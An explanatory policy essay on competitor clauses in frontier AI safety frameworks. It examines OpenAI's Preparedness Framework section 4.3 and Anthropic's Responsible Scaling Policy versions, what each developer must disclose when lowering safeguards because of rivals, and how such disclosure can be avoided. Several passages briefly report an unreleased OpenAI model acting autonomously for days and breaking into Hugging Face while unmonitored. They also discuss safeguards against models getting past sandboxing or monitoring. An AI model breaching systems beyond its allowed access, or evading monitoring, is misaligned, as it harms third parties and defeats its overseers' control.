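# Public acknowledgment requirements when AI developers lower safeguards because of competitors

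## Why a safety framework might allow weaker safeguards

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The major ones each publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what protections it will apply when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Some of these policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its own protections because of what other developers do. Some of these clauses include an acknowledgment requirement, under which the developer must either state publicly that it is making the change or publicly admit the risk that remains.

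According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, safety frameworks first appeared in late 2023 with Anthropic's initial policy, because conventional risk management may cope poorly with severe, large-scale risks from capabilities that do not exist yet. The research organisation METR reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework, and that four more joined later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. It adds that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

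### How the promise works

In a safety framework, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of dangerous capability. The safeguards must be in place before the company deploys the model or, in graver cases, before it develops the model further. They include filters that block misuse, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

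*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict framework. The company chooses one measurable indicator of risk, such as a test score, and another of how well its protections work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the protections must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company pauses development or deployment until they do. Published frameworks fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Most of the twelve qualify their promises to pause with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

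OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to accelerate AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, and it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

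OpenAI records the results of automated tests in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how effective they are, and the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, with oversight from a board committee.

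That is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

These promises have had practical consequences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports the company's conclusion that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to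 exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's conclusion triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

### Absolute and marginal risk

So far, the promised safeguards depend only on how dangerous the developer's own model is. A competitor clause introduces a different measure of danger, one that also depends on what other developers do.

The absolute risk of a system is the total risk of severe harm from it, whatever other developers do. Its marginal risk is what the system adds to the risk that other available systems already impose. As a formula:

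marginal risk = risk in the world with the system − risk in the world without it

The last term is the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups want to use an AI model to build a weapon. A careful developer's model would enable 20 of them to succeed if it had no safeguards, and 2 if it had safeguards. A rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, which enables all but one of those 20 groups to succeed. The remaining group can use only the careful developer's model.

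| Groups that succeed, out of 100 | Careful developer keeps safeguards | Careful developer drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No rival system | 2 | 20 |
| Rival's unprotected system available | 20 | 21 |

The absolute risk of the careful developer's unprotected model is 20 groups in both rows. Its marginal risk is 20 in the first row and 1 in the second, because the rival's model has already raised the baseline to 20. The safeguards have likewise become less valuable, since they used to stop 18 groups and now stop 1.

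This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two models are near-perfect substitutes for an attacker. If only 12 of the 20 groups can get hold of the rival's model, the baseline is 12, and dropping the safeguards lets another 8 groups succeed. A rival's model that seems dangerous but is expensive, hard to access or slightly less capable might therefore justify a much smaller reduction in safeguards than it appears to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model whose weights anyone can download adds little risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But the same paper cautions that most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against such baselines, so evaluators mostly do not produce the figure that the argument needs.

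*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines marginal risk as the difference from a *chosen* baseline, and developers choose different ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline in which attackers have no language models, estimated largely from historical frequencies and expert judgment. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Neither baseline changes when a competitor makes a reckless release, whereas the reasoning behind a competitor clause depends on a baseline that does.

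### The argument for an exception

The argument is that if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, people who want to cause harm can use it, so the baseline risk rises. The careful developer's safeguards then prevent less harm than before, because many of the people they block can use the rival's system instead. OpenAI gives essentially this rationale for its own clause.

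Meanwhile, the burden of maintaining the safeguards stays the same, and it can be large. OpenAI now requires new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and The Next Web put the computing overhead of that monitoring at roughly 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company's safety requirements slow its releases, and mentions that it has held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, to meet its standards. A developer in this position can reasonably ask why it should keep safeguards that no longer protect many people. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has raised a similar concern that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

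Other industries also use relative safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites European transport regulation, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Mature industries usually compare new systems against a stable baseline, but in AI the baseline is competitors' latest models. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which absolute risk rises across the whole industry without anyone detecting it.

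The invented numbers show how that could happen. With both models unprotected, 21 groups succeed. Suppose ten more developers arrive one after another, and each adds one group compared with the models already available. Each can truthfully claim a marginal risk of 1, but the total rises to 31, compared with 2 when the careful developer was alone and kept its safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and suggests that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Exponential growth seems hard to establish in advance, but the paper is right about the direction, and a purely marginal test would not stop the increase.

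The same paper distinguishes between closed and open-weight models, a distinction that affects how long an exception should last. A company can withdraw a closed model, which runs on its own servers, almost at once, but nobody can recall open weights after release. If the rival's dangerous system is closed, the baseline may fall again when the rival fixes or withdraws it, leaving less reason for weaker safeguards. But if the careful developer has released open weights in the meantime, it cannot withdraw them.

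None of this refutes the three-step argument. Keeping every safeguard may add very little safety if a rival's system is as capable, as easy to obtain and as unprotected as the developer believes, but somebody has to establish that it is.

### The developer as its own judge

Under OpenAI's framework, OpenAI itself judges whether the exception applies, although it would profit from the exception. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership decides, and a committee of its board provides oversight, so all three are part of the organisation. OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, whether the rival's protections are worse than its own, and whether relaxing its own would add much risk. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third.

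OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to the Greek trade outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This confirms that a developer would gain something by relaxing its safeguards. It also suggests that a developer often cannot know the facts about its rivals on which a competitor clause depends.

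A developer could invoke the clause for commercial advantage when the stated conditions do not hold, which can be called opportunistic use, but it could also misjudge the conditions honestly. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Monitoring was not running on the model, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the press that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer can misjudge a model that it built and can test at will, its assessment of a competitor's model deserves even more caution.

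These judgments get little outside review. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve developers zero on involving internal auditors, and found that only Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had firmly committed to third-party reviews of compliance. Anthropic's commitment covered whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were sound. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading companies had fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

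Stelling and colleagues found standards that depend on competitors in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta and in an earlier version of Anthropic's. When several developers have such standards, one that lowers its safeguards, by mistake or otherwise, also lowers the baseline the others compare themselves with, which makes their exceptions easier to justify.

An acknowledgment requirement is one proposed check on this. It leaves the decision with the developer but, at least on paper, prevents it from weakening safeguards without telling anyone. A company that wants to use the exception has to say so publicly and make claims about a rival, its own safeguards and the danger to the public, all of which outsiders can dispute. Advocates can hope that having to make the announcement might deter a developer whose reasons would not hold up to scrutiny. If a developer does go ahead, governments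 might learn from the announcement that a dangerous system has been released and that voluntary restraint is starting to break down.

A requirement could deliver either benefit without the other. A company might not mind public criticism but still alert officials by announcing the change, or it might fear criticism enough to lower its safeguards secretly, so that nobody is alerted. Whether the requirement is worth having therefore depends on whether having to announce the change deters opportunistic use, whether the announcement reaches governments in a form and at a time that lets them act, and what evidence or outside verification people would need to believe it.

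## What developers have promised to say publicly

A developer that weakens its safeguards because of a rival could tell the public that it has changed one of its own rules, that the rival's conduct was the reason, and how much danger remains. OpenAI has promised to announce the change. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its main promise was to admit the danger. Its current policy calls for some version of all three statements.

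### What OpenAI has to establish

OpenAI put its competitor clause in a short section of the Preparedness Framework, section 4.3, headed "Marginal risk". The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three tracked areas, without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

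- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

The framework's trigger includes systems that a rival has developed but not released. An unreleased model adds to risk only if someone steals it, its owner misuses it or it causes harm on its own, so it is much less useful to outside attackers than a public one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the OpenAI post that announced the policy, describes a narrower trigger, in which a rival "releases a high-risk system", as quoted in the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The framework itself is more permissive than the post and presumably takes precedence.

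OpenAI has to confirm that the scenario "has occurred", so a forecast that a rival is about to do something reckless would not satisfy the trigger.

Rigorous confirmation could be difficult. OpenAI tests its own models using a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, together with the best available supporting software, to find out the most that an attacker could extract. It could do much the same with a rival's open-weight model. With a closed model, it would normally have only the product the rival sells, and with an unreleased one, it might have little more than press reports and the rival's own statements. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI plans to judge other developers' safeguards from whatever public evidence exists. OpenAI does not specify what evidence would count as rigorous confirmation, how confident it would need to be, or whether anyone else would check.

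If the trigger is met, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly" the level of safeguards it requires "in that capability area". A rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would therefore not justify relaxing OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. But the clause changes the requirement itself rather than waiving it for one model, so OpenAI's later models in the same area would also start from the lower level.

The condition about overall risk concerns how much risk OpenAI would add to what the rival's model already poses. In the earlier example with 100 groups, dropping every safeguard let 1 more group succeed if the rival's model was a near-perfect substitute, and 8 more if the rival's model was harder to get. An increase of 8 is surely meaningful, but an increase of 1 might not be, even though a single group could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI doesn't specify how large an increase must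 be to count as meaningful, and it has not promised to publish its assessment.

The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival, so if the rival has no safeguards, a filter that stopped one attacker in twenty would be more protective. The condition does prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level or below, which fits its stated purpose of avoiding a race to the bottom. Applying it also requires somebody to rank two sets of safeguards. OpenAI's list includes training a model to refuse, monitoring users and limiting access to trusted customers. If a rival relies mainly on identity checks and OpenAI mainly on refusals, it may not be obvious whose protections are stronger.

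OpenAI promises evidence for only one condition, that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. The evidence does not have to show that the rival's model is dangerous or that overall risk has stayed level, which outsiders would probably want to check first. The acknowledgment must be public, but OpenAI does not specify who will receive the supporting information.

### What OpenAI's acknowledgment can leave out

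The acknowledgment requirement in OpenAI's framework is one line long. A statement such as "We have adjusted our required safeguards for biological and chemical capability under section 4.3" would appear to satisfy it. Anyone who looked up the section could infer that a rival had prompted the change, but would not learn which rival, which safeguards OpenAI had relaxed, by how much, or for which models.

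The change log for version 2 suggests how uninformative such a statement could be. OpenAI's entry on the competitor clause describes an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards and reinforcing responsible practices across the industry". Someone who read only that entry would not realise that the clause permits weaker safeguards.

OpenAI also sets no deadline. Its phrase "are making the adjustment" suggests that the statement should come at about the same time as the change. The 2025 announcement may set a stricter requirement. As quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, OpenAI wrote that it "would first rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed, then listed the acknowledgment and the other conditions in the same sentence. If "first" applies to the whole list, the public would hear about the change before it took effect. The framework's clause does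 not include the word "first".

OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards in response to a rival sets no end date for the change. OpenAI does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival withdraws its system or adds protections, or to review the adjustment after a set period. It does expect to review the whole framework at least once a year, and could reconsider the adjustment then. The acknowledgment is meant for the general public, and OpenAI does not commit to notifying any government.

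Nobody outside OpenAI has to confirm the facts behind an adjustment. The framework provides for third-party evaluations of OpenAI's own models "when available and feasible", and the Safety Advisory Group may seek independent expert opinions. An adjustment would go through the ordinary internal process. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group and can make decisions without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but the clause does not require either to approve an adjustment in advance.

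Some of the missing detail might come out in other disclosures. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, plus information about safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. If it released a model under weaker requirements, readers could compare the new safeguards with the old ones. However, OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures to protect safety or its intellectual property. It also promises them only for deployments, while a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust those safeguards too, and the public might then get only the one-line acknowledgment.

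### The rewrite and OpenAI's second framework

This wording may not last, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, which dates the company's update to 18 August 2026, says more mildly that OpenAI is looking to "evolve" the policy. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Jakub Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. That is close to the concern behind the competitor clause, but his remark leaves unclear whether OpenAI will keep, tighten or drop the clause.

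OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Two weeks after the August update, *Path to Astra* still linked the words "our Preparedness Framework" to the announcement of the April 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, which Astra has now reached in cybersecurity. The April 2025 text gives examples of suitable safeguards only for the High level, so anyone checking whether OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for a Critical model would have to piece together a baseline from posts about individual models.

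OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It contains no competitor clause or acknowledgment requirement. It did not replace the earlier policy, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the framework on 28 May.

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk sufficiently. The framework has no exception for a rival's conduct. On paper, OpenAI could relax a requirement in the Preparedness Framework and still have to provide the same protection under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This may not constrain OpenAI much in practice, because it decides what level of risk is acceptable and lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models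 among the sources for its risk assessments.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a more demanding publication rule. When OpenAI makes a material update to it, the company must publish the changes and its justifications in a change log within 30 days. If lowering safeguards required such an update, the public would get OpenAI's reasons as well as notice of the change, though possibly a month late. The rule covers only this document, so OpenAI could change its other policy without triggering it.

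### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, addresses competitors in a footnote to the procedure for changing the policy. Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections, and the rival's actions therefore pose a serious risk for the world. The reasoning is that Anthropic would be adding little to that risk.

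These conditions were looser than OpenAI's. Anthropic could use the exception on the basis of a forecast about the rival, which it did not promise to confirm rigorously. It also did not promise to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic justified the exception by assuming that its own contribution would be small, but it did not promise to test that assumption before using the exception.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise about what it would say afterwards. It would acknowledge "the overall level of risk posed by AI systems (including ours)" and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate that risk down to acceptable levels. In the earlier example, with both models unprotected, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge that 21 groups would succeed. OpenAI's risk test concerns the increase from 20 to 21, and OpenAI does not have to publish either number.

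The footnote did not include the word "publicly", and Anthropic did not specify where the admission would appear or promise to name the rival. The change itself would still have been hard to hide. Anthropic promised to update the public version of the policy before any change took effect and to record the differences in a change log. The footnote was part of the procedure for policy changes, so lowering safeguards would also have needed approval from Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the policy describes as an external body.

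In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separately promised to notify a relevant US government body if one of its models required protections stronger than ASL-2, the standard that then applied to all of its models. Officials would have learned from that notice that a model was dangerous, but not that Anthropic had relaxed the protections on it.

The footnote was probably not new in May 2025. In its list of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 as a minor revision to a different footnote, one that clarifies which insiders the security standard covers. The competitor footnote was therefore almost certainly already in version 2.1, from March 2025. The published summary of version 2.1's changes does not mention it, which suggests that it goes back to version 2.0, from October 2024.

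### Anthropic's current rules

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, arguing that one developer's restraint cannot keep total risk low if others do not follow. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

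This reverses the role that competitors play. Under the old policy, Anthropic owed certain safeguards unless a rival was reckless. Under the new one, some of its strongest promises apply only if it learns something reassuring about its rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. ("Highly capable" here means that a model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or is associated with a dramatic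 acceleration of AI progress.)

A reckless rival may now keep these promises from ever taking effect, rather than triggering an exception to them. Anthropic would then have no lowering of safeguards to announce, even though the rival had affected how careful it was obliged to be. The company does keep some fixed commitments. It plans to maintain protections against biological and chemical misuse at least as strong as its present ones, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the competitor commitments do not cover.

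Most of the disclosure has moved into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. There it must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is small. It must also analyse the risk that remains from each threat after its protections. These duties apply whether or not the safeguards have changed. In the example, a company with an unprotected model would have to discuss the 20 groups its model could help, and could not rely on the marginal figure of 1.

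A further duty applies if Anthropic determines that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high in absolute terms, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that other systems already pose. Its report must then cover four subjects:

1. how its current and future models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors;
2. how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
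3. any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy;
4. what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation, including its contact with policymakers and other developers.

The second of these is the clearest requirement in any of the policies to explain how a rival influenced a decision, whereas OpenAI only has to acknowledge the adjustment.

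Anthropic also requires more senior approval for decisions of this kind. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a marginal-risk argument "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. On paper, this gives the trust, which Anthropic describes as external, a veto. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic only had to consult the trust when lowering its safeguards.

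Anthropic must provide the four-part analysis when a marginal argument is "partly" its justification, but it needs the extra approval from the board and the trust only when the argument plays a major role. It could therefore publish a marginal argument without that approval if someone at the company considered the argument secondary, and the policy does not specify who makes that judgment. The approval also applies to the report, and Anthropic expects to deploy some models internally between reports and explain those decisions in the next one. The board and the trust might therefore sometimes be approving a decision that the company had already carried out.

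Anthropic will report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, but generally not until a later Risk Report, which could be months away. When it changes the policy itself, it now promises to publish the new version "prior to or on" the effective date. Under version 2.2, it promised to publish changes before they took effect.

Redactions could also hide part of the explanation, since a comparison with competitors may contain commercial or security secrets. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. An outside reviewer must see a nearly complete report only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust requests a review. A review requested by the trust may be private and may cover only some sections.

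Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Its change log lists no changes to the marginal-risk rules in that period, but with revisions this frequent, any description of the policy may soon be out of date.

### The promises compared

The table sets out which statements each text requires.

| Text | That it changed a rule | That a rival was the reason | How much risk remains |
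|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Yes, publicly, with no deadline | Only by implication | No. OpenAI must assess the change in overall risk but need not publish the assessment |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Yes, for material updates to this document, within 30 days | Only if that is the justification for the update | No general admission. OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments when it launches a model |
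| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Yes, before the change took effect | Not expressly | Yes, for AI systems overall, including its own |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes, by the effective date for policy changes, and generally in a later Risk Report for changes in practice | Yes, if industry-wide risk is high and the marginal argument is part of the justification | Yes, for each threat, in every Risk Report |

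The differences affect what outsiders can question or test. If a company announces only that it has changed a rule, people can ask why, but they have no claim to dispute. If it blames a rival, the rival can answer, and researchers may be able to test the rival's model. A figure for the remaining risk, or a frank description of it, is the hardest statement to turn into good publicity because it concerns the company's own product as well as the rival's. OpenAI can meet its acknowledgment requirement without disclosing the remaining risk. Anthropic has to disclose it whether or not a competitor has done anything. This avoids an awkward special announcement, but readers may more easily overlook the admission in a long periodic report.

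Anthropic's version now gives governments a smaller role. The 2025 footnote committed the company to argue for regulation to the US government if it lowered its safeguards. The 2026 policy calls for the company to describe any advocacy it has done, and its governance commitments no longer include the notice to a US government body that version 2.2 required for more dangerous models.

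## Ways to lower safeguards without an acknowledgment

Under section 4.3, OpenAI must make a public acknowledgment only if it lowers the level of safeguards it requires in a capability area because another developer's dangerous system lacks comparable protections. It does not have to make one if it keeps the required level but accepts weaker evidence that a model meets it. It also does not have to make one if it lowers the level to save money or because it has changed its mind about a threat, since neither reason is a response to a rival.

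Anthropic's old footnote had a similarly narrow trigger. Its current policy partly fixes this, because it can require Anthropic to explain a competitor's influence even when no rule has changed. But this duty applies only if Anthropic has relied on a marginal-risk argument, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has.

A developer can therefore weaken its safeguards in several ways without breaking its promise to acknowledge the change.

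### Counting a rival's risk in an ordinary decision

Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework, the group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could cause and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, which it estimates by reviewing their models and any public evidence of the protections on them.

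A rival's reckless release could therefore lead the group to decide that weaker protections are sufficient, without any formal adjustment under section 4.3. OpenAI would not have to confirm the facts rigorously, stay more protective than the rival or acknowledge anything. Suppose the careful developer in the earlier example weakens its filters so that its model would help 10 of the 100 groups succeed instead of 2. That adds 8 successful groups if there is no rival system, but at most 1 if the rival's unprotected model is available. A committee that measures risk with the rival's model as the baseline might well call the weaker filters sufficient.

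OpenAI could reply that section 4.3 is the specific rule for this situation, so the group cannot use section 4.2 to avoid it. That reading is sensible, but the framework does not define where ordinary weighing ends and an adjustment begins, and OpenAI describes its general approach in the change log as a "focus on marginal risk". The route is limited because section 4.2 counts only systems that rivals have deployed, while section 4.3 also covers systems they have developed but not deployed. OpenAI might also reveal the argument in the reasons it publishes for major deployments.

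The group's finding is not final either, because OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) graded passages of the framework by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's decision-makers towards an action, on a scale from allowing it to encouraging, requesting and demanding it. They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It also allows the chief executive to bypass evaluations, reject the advisory group's recommendations and deploy more dangerous systems, "especially if other AI developers do so".

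The first of these conclusions depends heavily on the method. Coggins and colleagues count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they stress that the framework is just a PDF file, so it is hard to see how any voluntary policy could meet their standard. Their finding about the chief executive is more informative, because that freedom applies to every deployment, not just to adjustments under section 4.3.

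### Reading a rule narrowly

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. An outside review of the policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards.

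Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI responded that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability (Nolan, 2026).

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get past the company's sandboxing or monitoring. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the safeguards exist to address the risk described beside them. But the framework already lets OpenAI cite a model's lack of autonomous capability, supported by test results, when it argues that misalignment is under control. A model without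 much autonomy can therefore meet the requirement fairly easily, but OpenAI still has to document the case, whereas under OpenAI's reading the requirement never applies to such a model.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument, although the wording is open to dispute. A separate table supports them, since it calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has High capability in any tracked category. However, this language appears in the table's entry on long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response".

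OpenAI did not owe an acknowledgment, whichever side was right. It said it had not lowered anything, and neither side suggested that a rival was involved. OpenAI did answer the criticism publicly, so outsiders learned how it interpreted the rule.

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI models that had reportedly operated on their own for days broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because a test run may not count as a "large-scale internal deployment".

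Developers can also lower safeguards without an acknowledgment by deciding that a model is not a "frontier" model. OpenAI promises to test every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told them that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

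### Rewriting the framework

A developer can also change the rule itself. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it listed twelve key changes in a change log. Some openly reduced what the policy covered. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and gave lower priority to safety drills.

According to Goldman and Kahn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. He said OpenAI had made this change quietly, but he was "overall happy" that it had updated the policy.

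None of the change log's twelve entries mentions less testing of fine-tuned models, which supports Adler's complaint about disclosure. The evidence that the earlier policy required more testing is Adler's own account. Under a footnote in the new policy, models that OpenAI fine-tunes from one it has already judged to be below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning a model to test it only as an example of what it might do before releasing the weights.

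There may be a good technical case for this. Most fine-tuning probably does not create dangerous new capabilities, and testing every version would be expensive. The framework still covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a developer usually discovers an unexpected increase by testing. OpenAI could also point out that it described its log only as "key changes". But a reader who relied on the log would not have known that the requirement had changed. Because OpenAI did not attribute the change to a rival, its new competitor clause did not require it to tell them.

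Anthropic was more open when it narrowed its security standard a month later, in May 2025. The ASL-3 Security Standard sets out how well Anthropic must protect more dangerous models against theft. Previously, the only insiders it expressly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, very capable people with inside access who are working for a government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop either group.

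Anthropic announced the change in its public log under the date it took effect, and published a version of the policy with the edits marked. It called the change a "minor revision" and gave no reason for it in the summary. People may reasonably disagree about whether it was minor, since an employee with legitimate access can avoid many of the defences that stop outsiders. They can debate this because Anthropic disclosed exactly which requirement it had relaxed. The log does not show whether the company's actual security became weaker, or whether cost or competition influenced the decision.

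A developer can also rewrite a requirement it has missed so that it now complies. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned. The new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. Anthropic also noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic volunteered the information, but a less forthcoming company could have made the same changes without mentioning the shortfalls.

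Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments across the industry had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders need both a change log and the reasons for each change, because it is otherwise hard to tell a sensible update from a retreat. OpenAI left a change out of its log, and Anthropic's summary did not give the reason for one of its changes.

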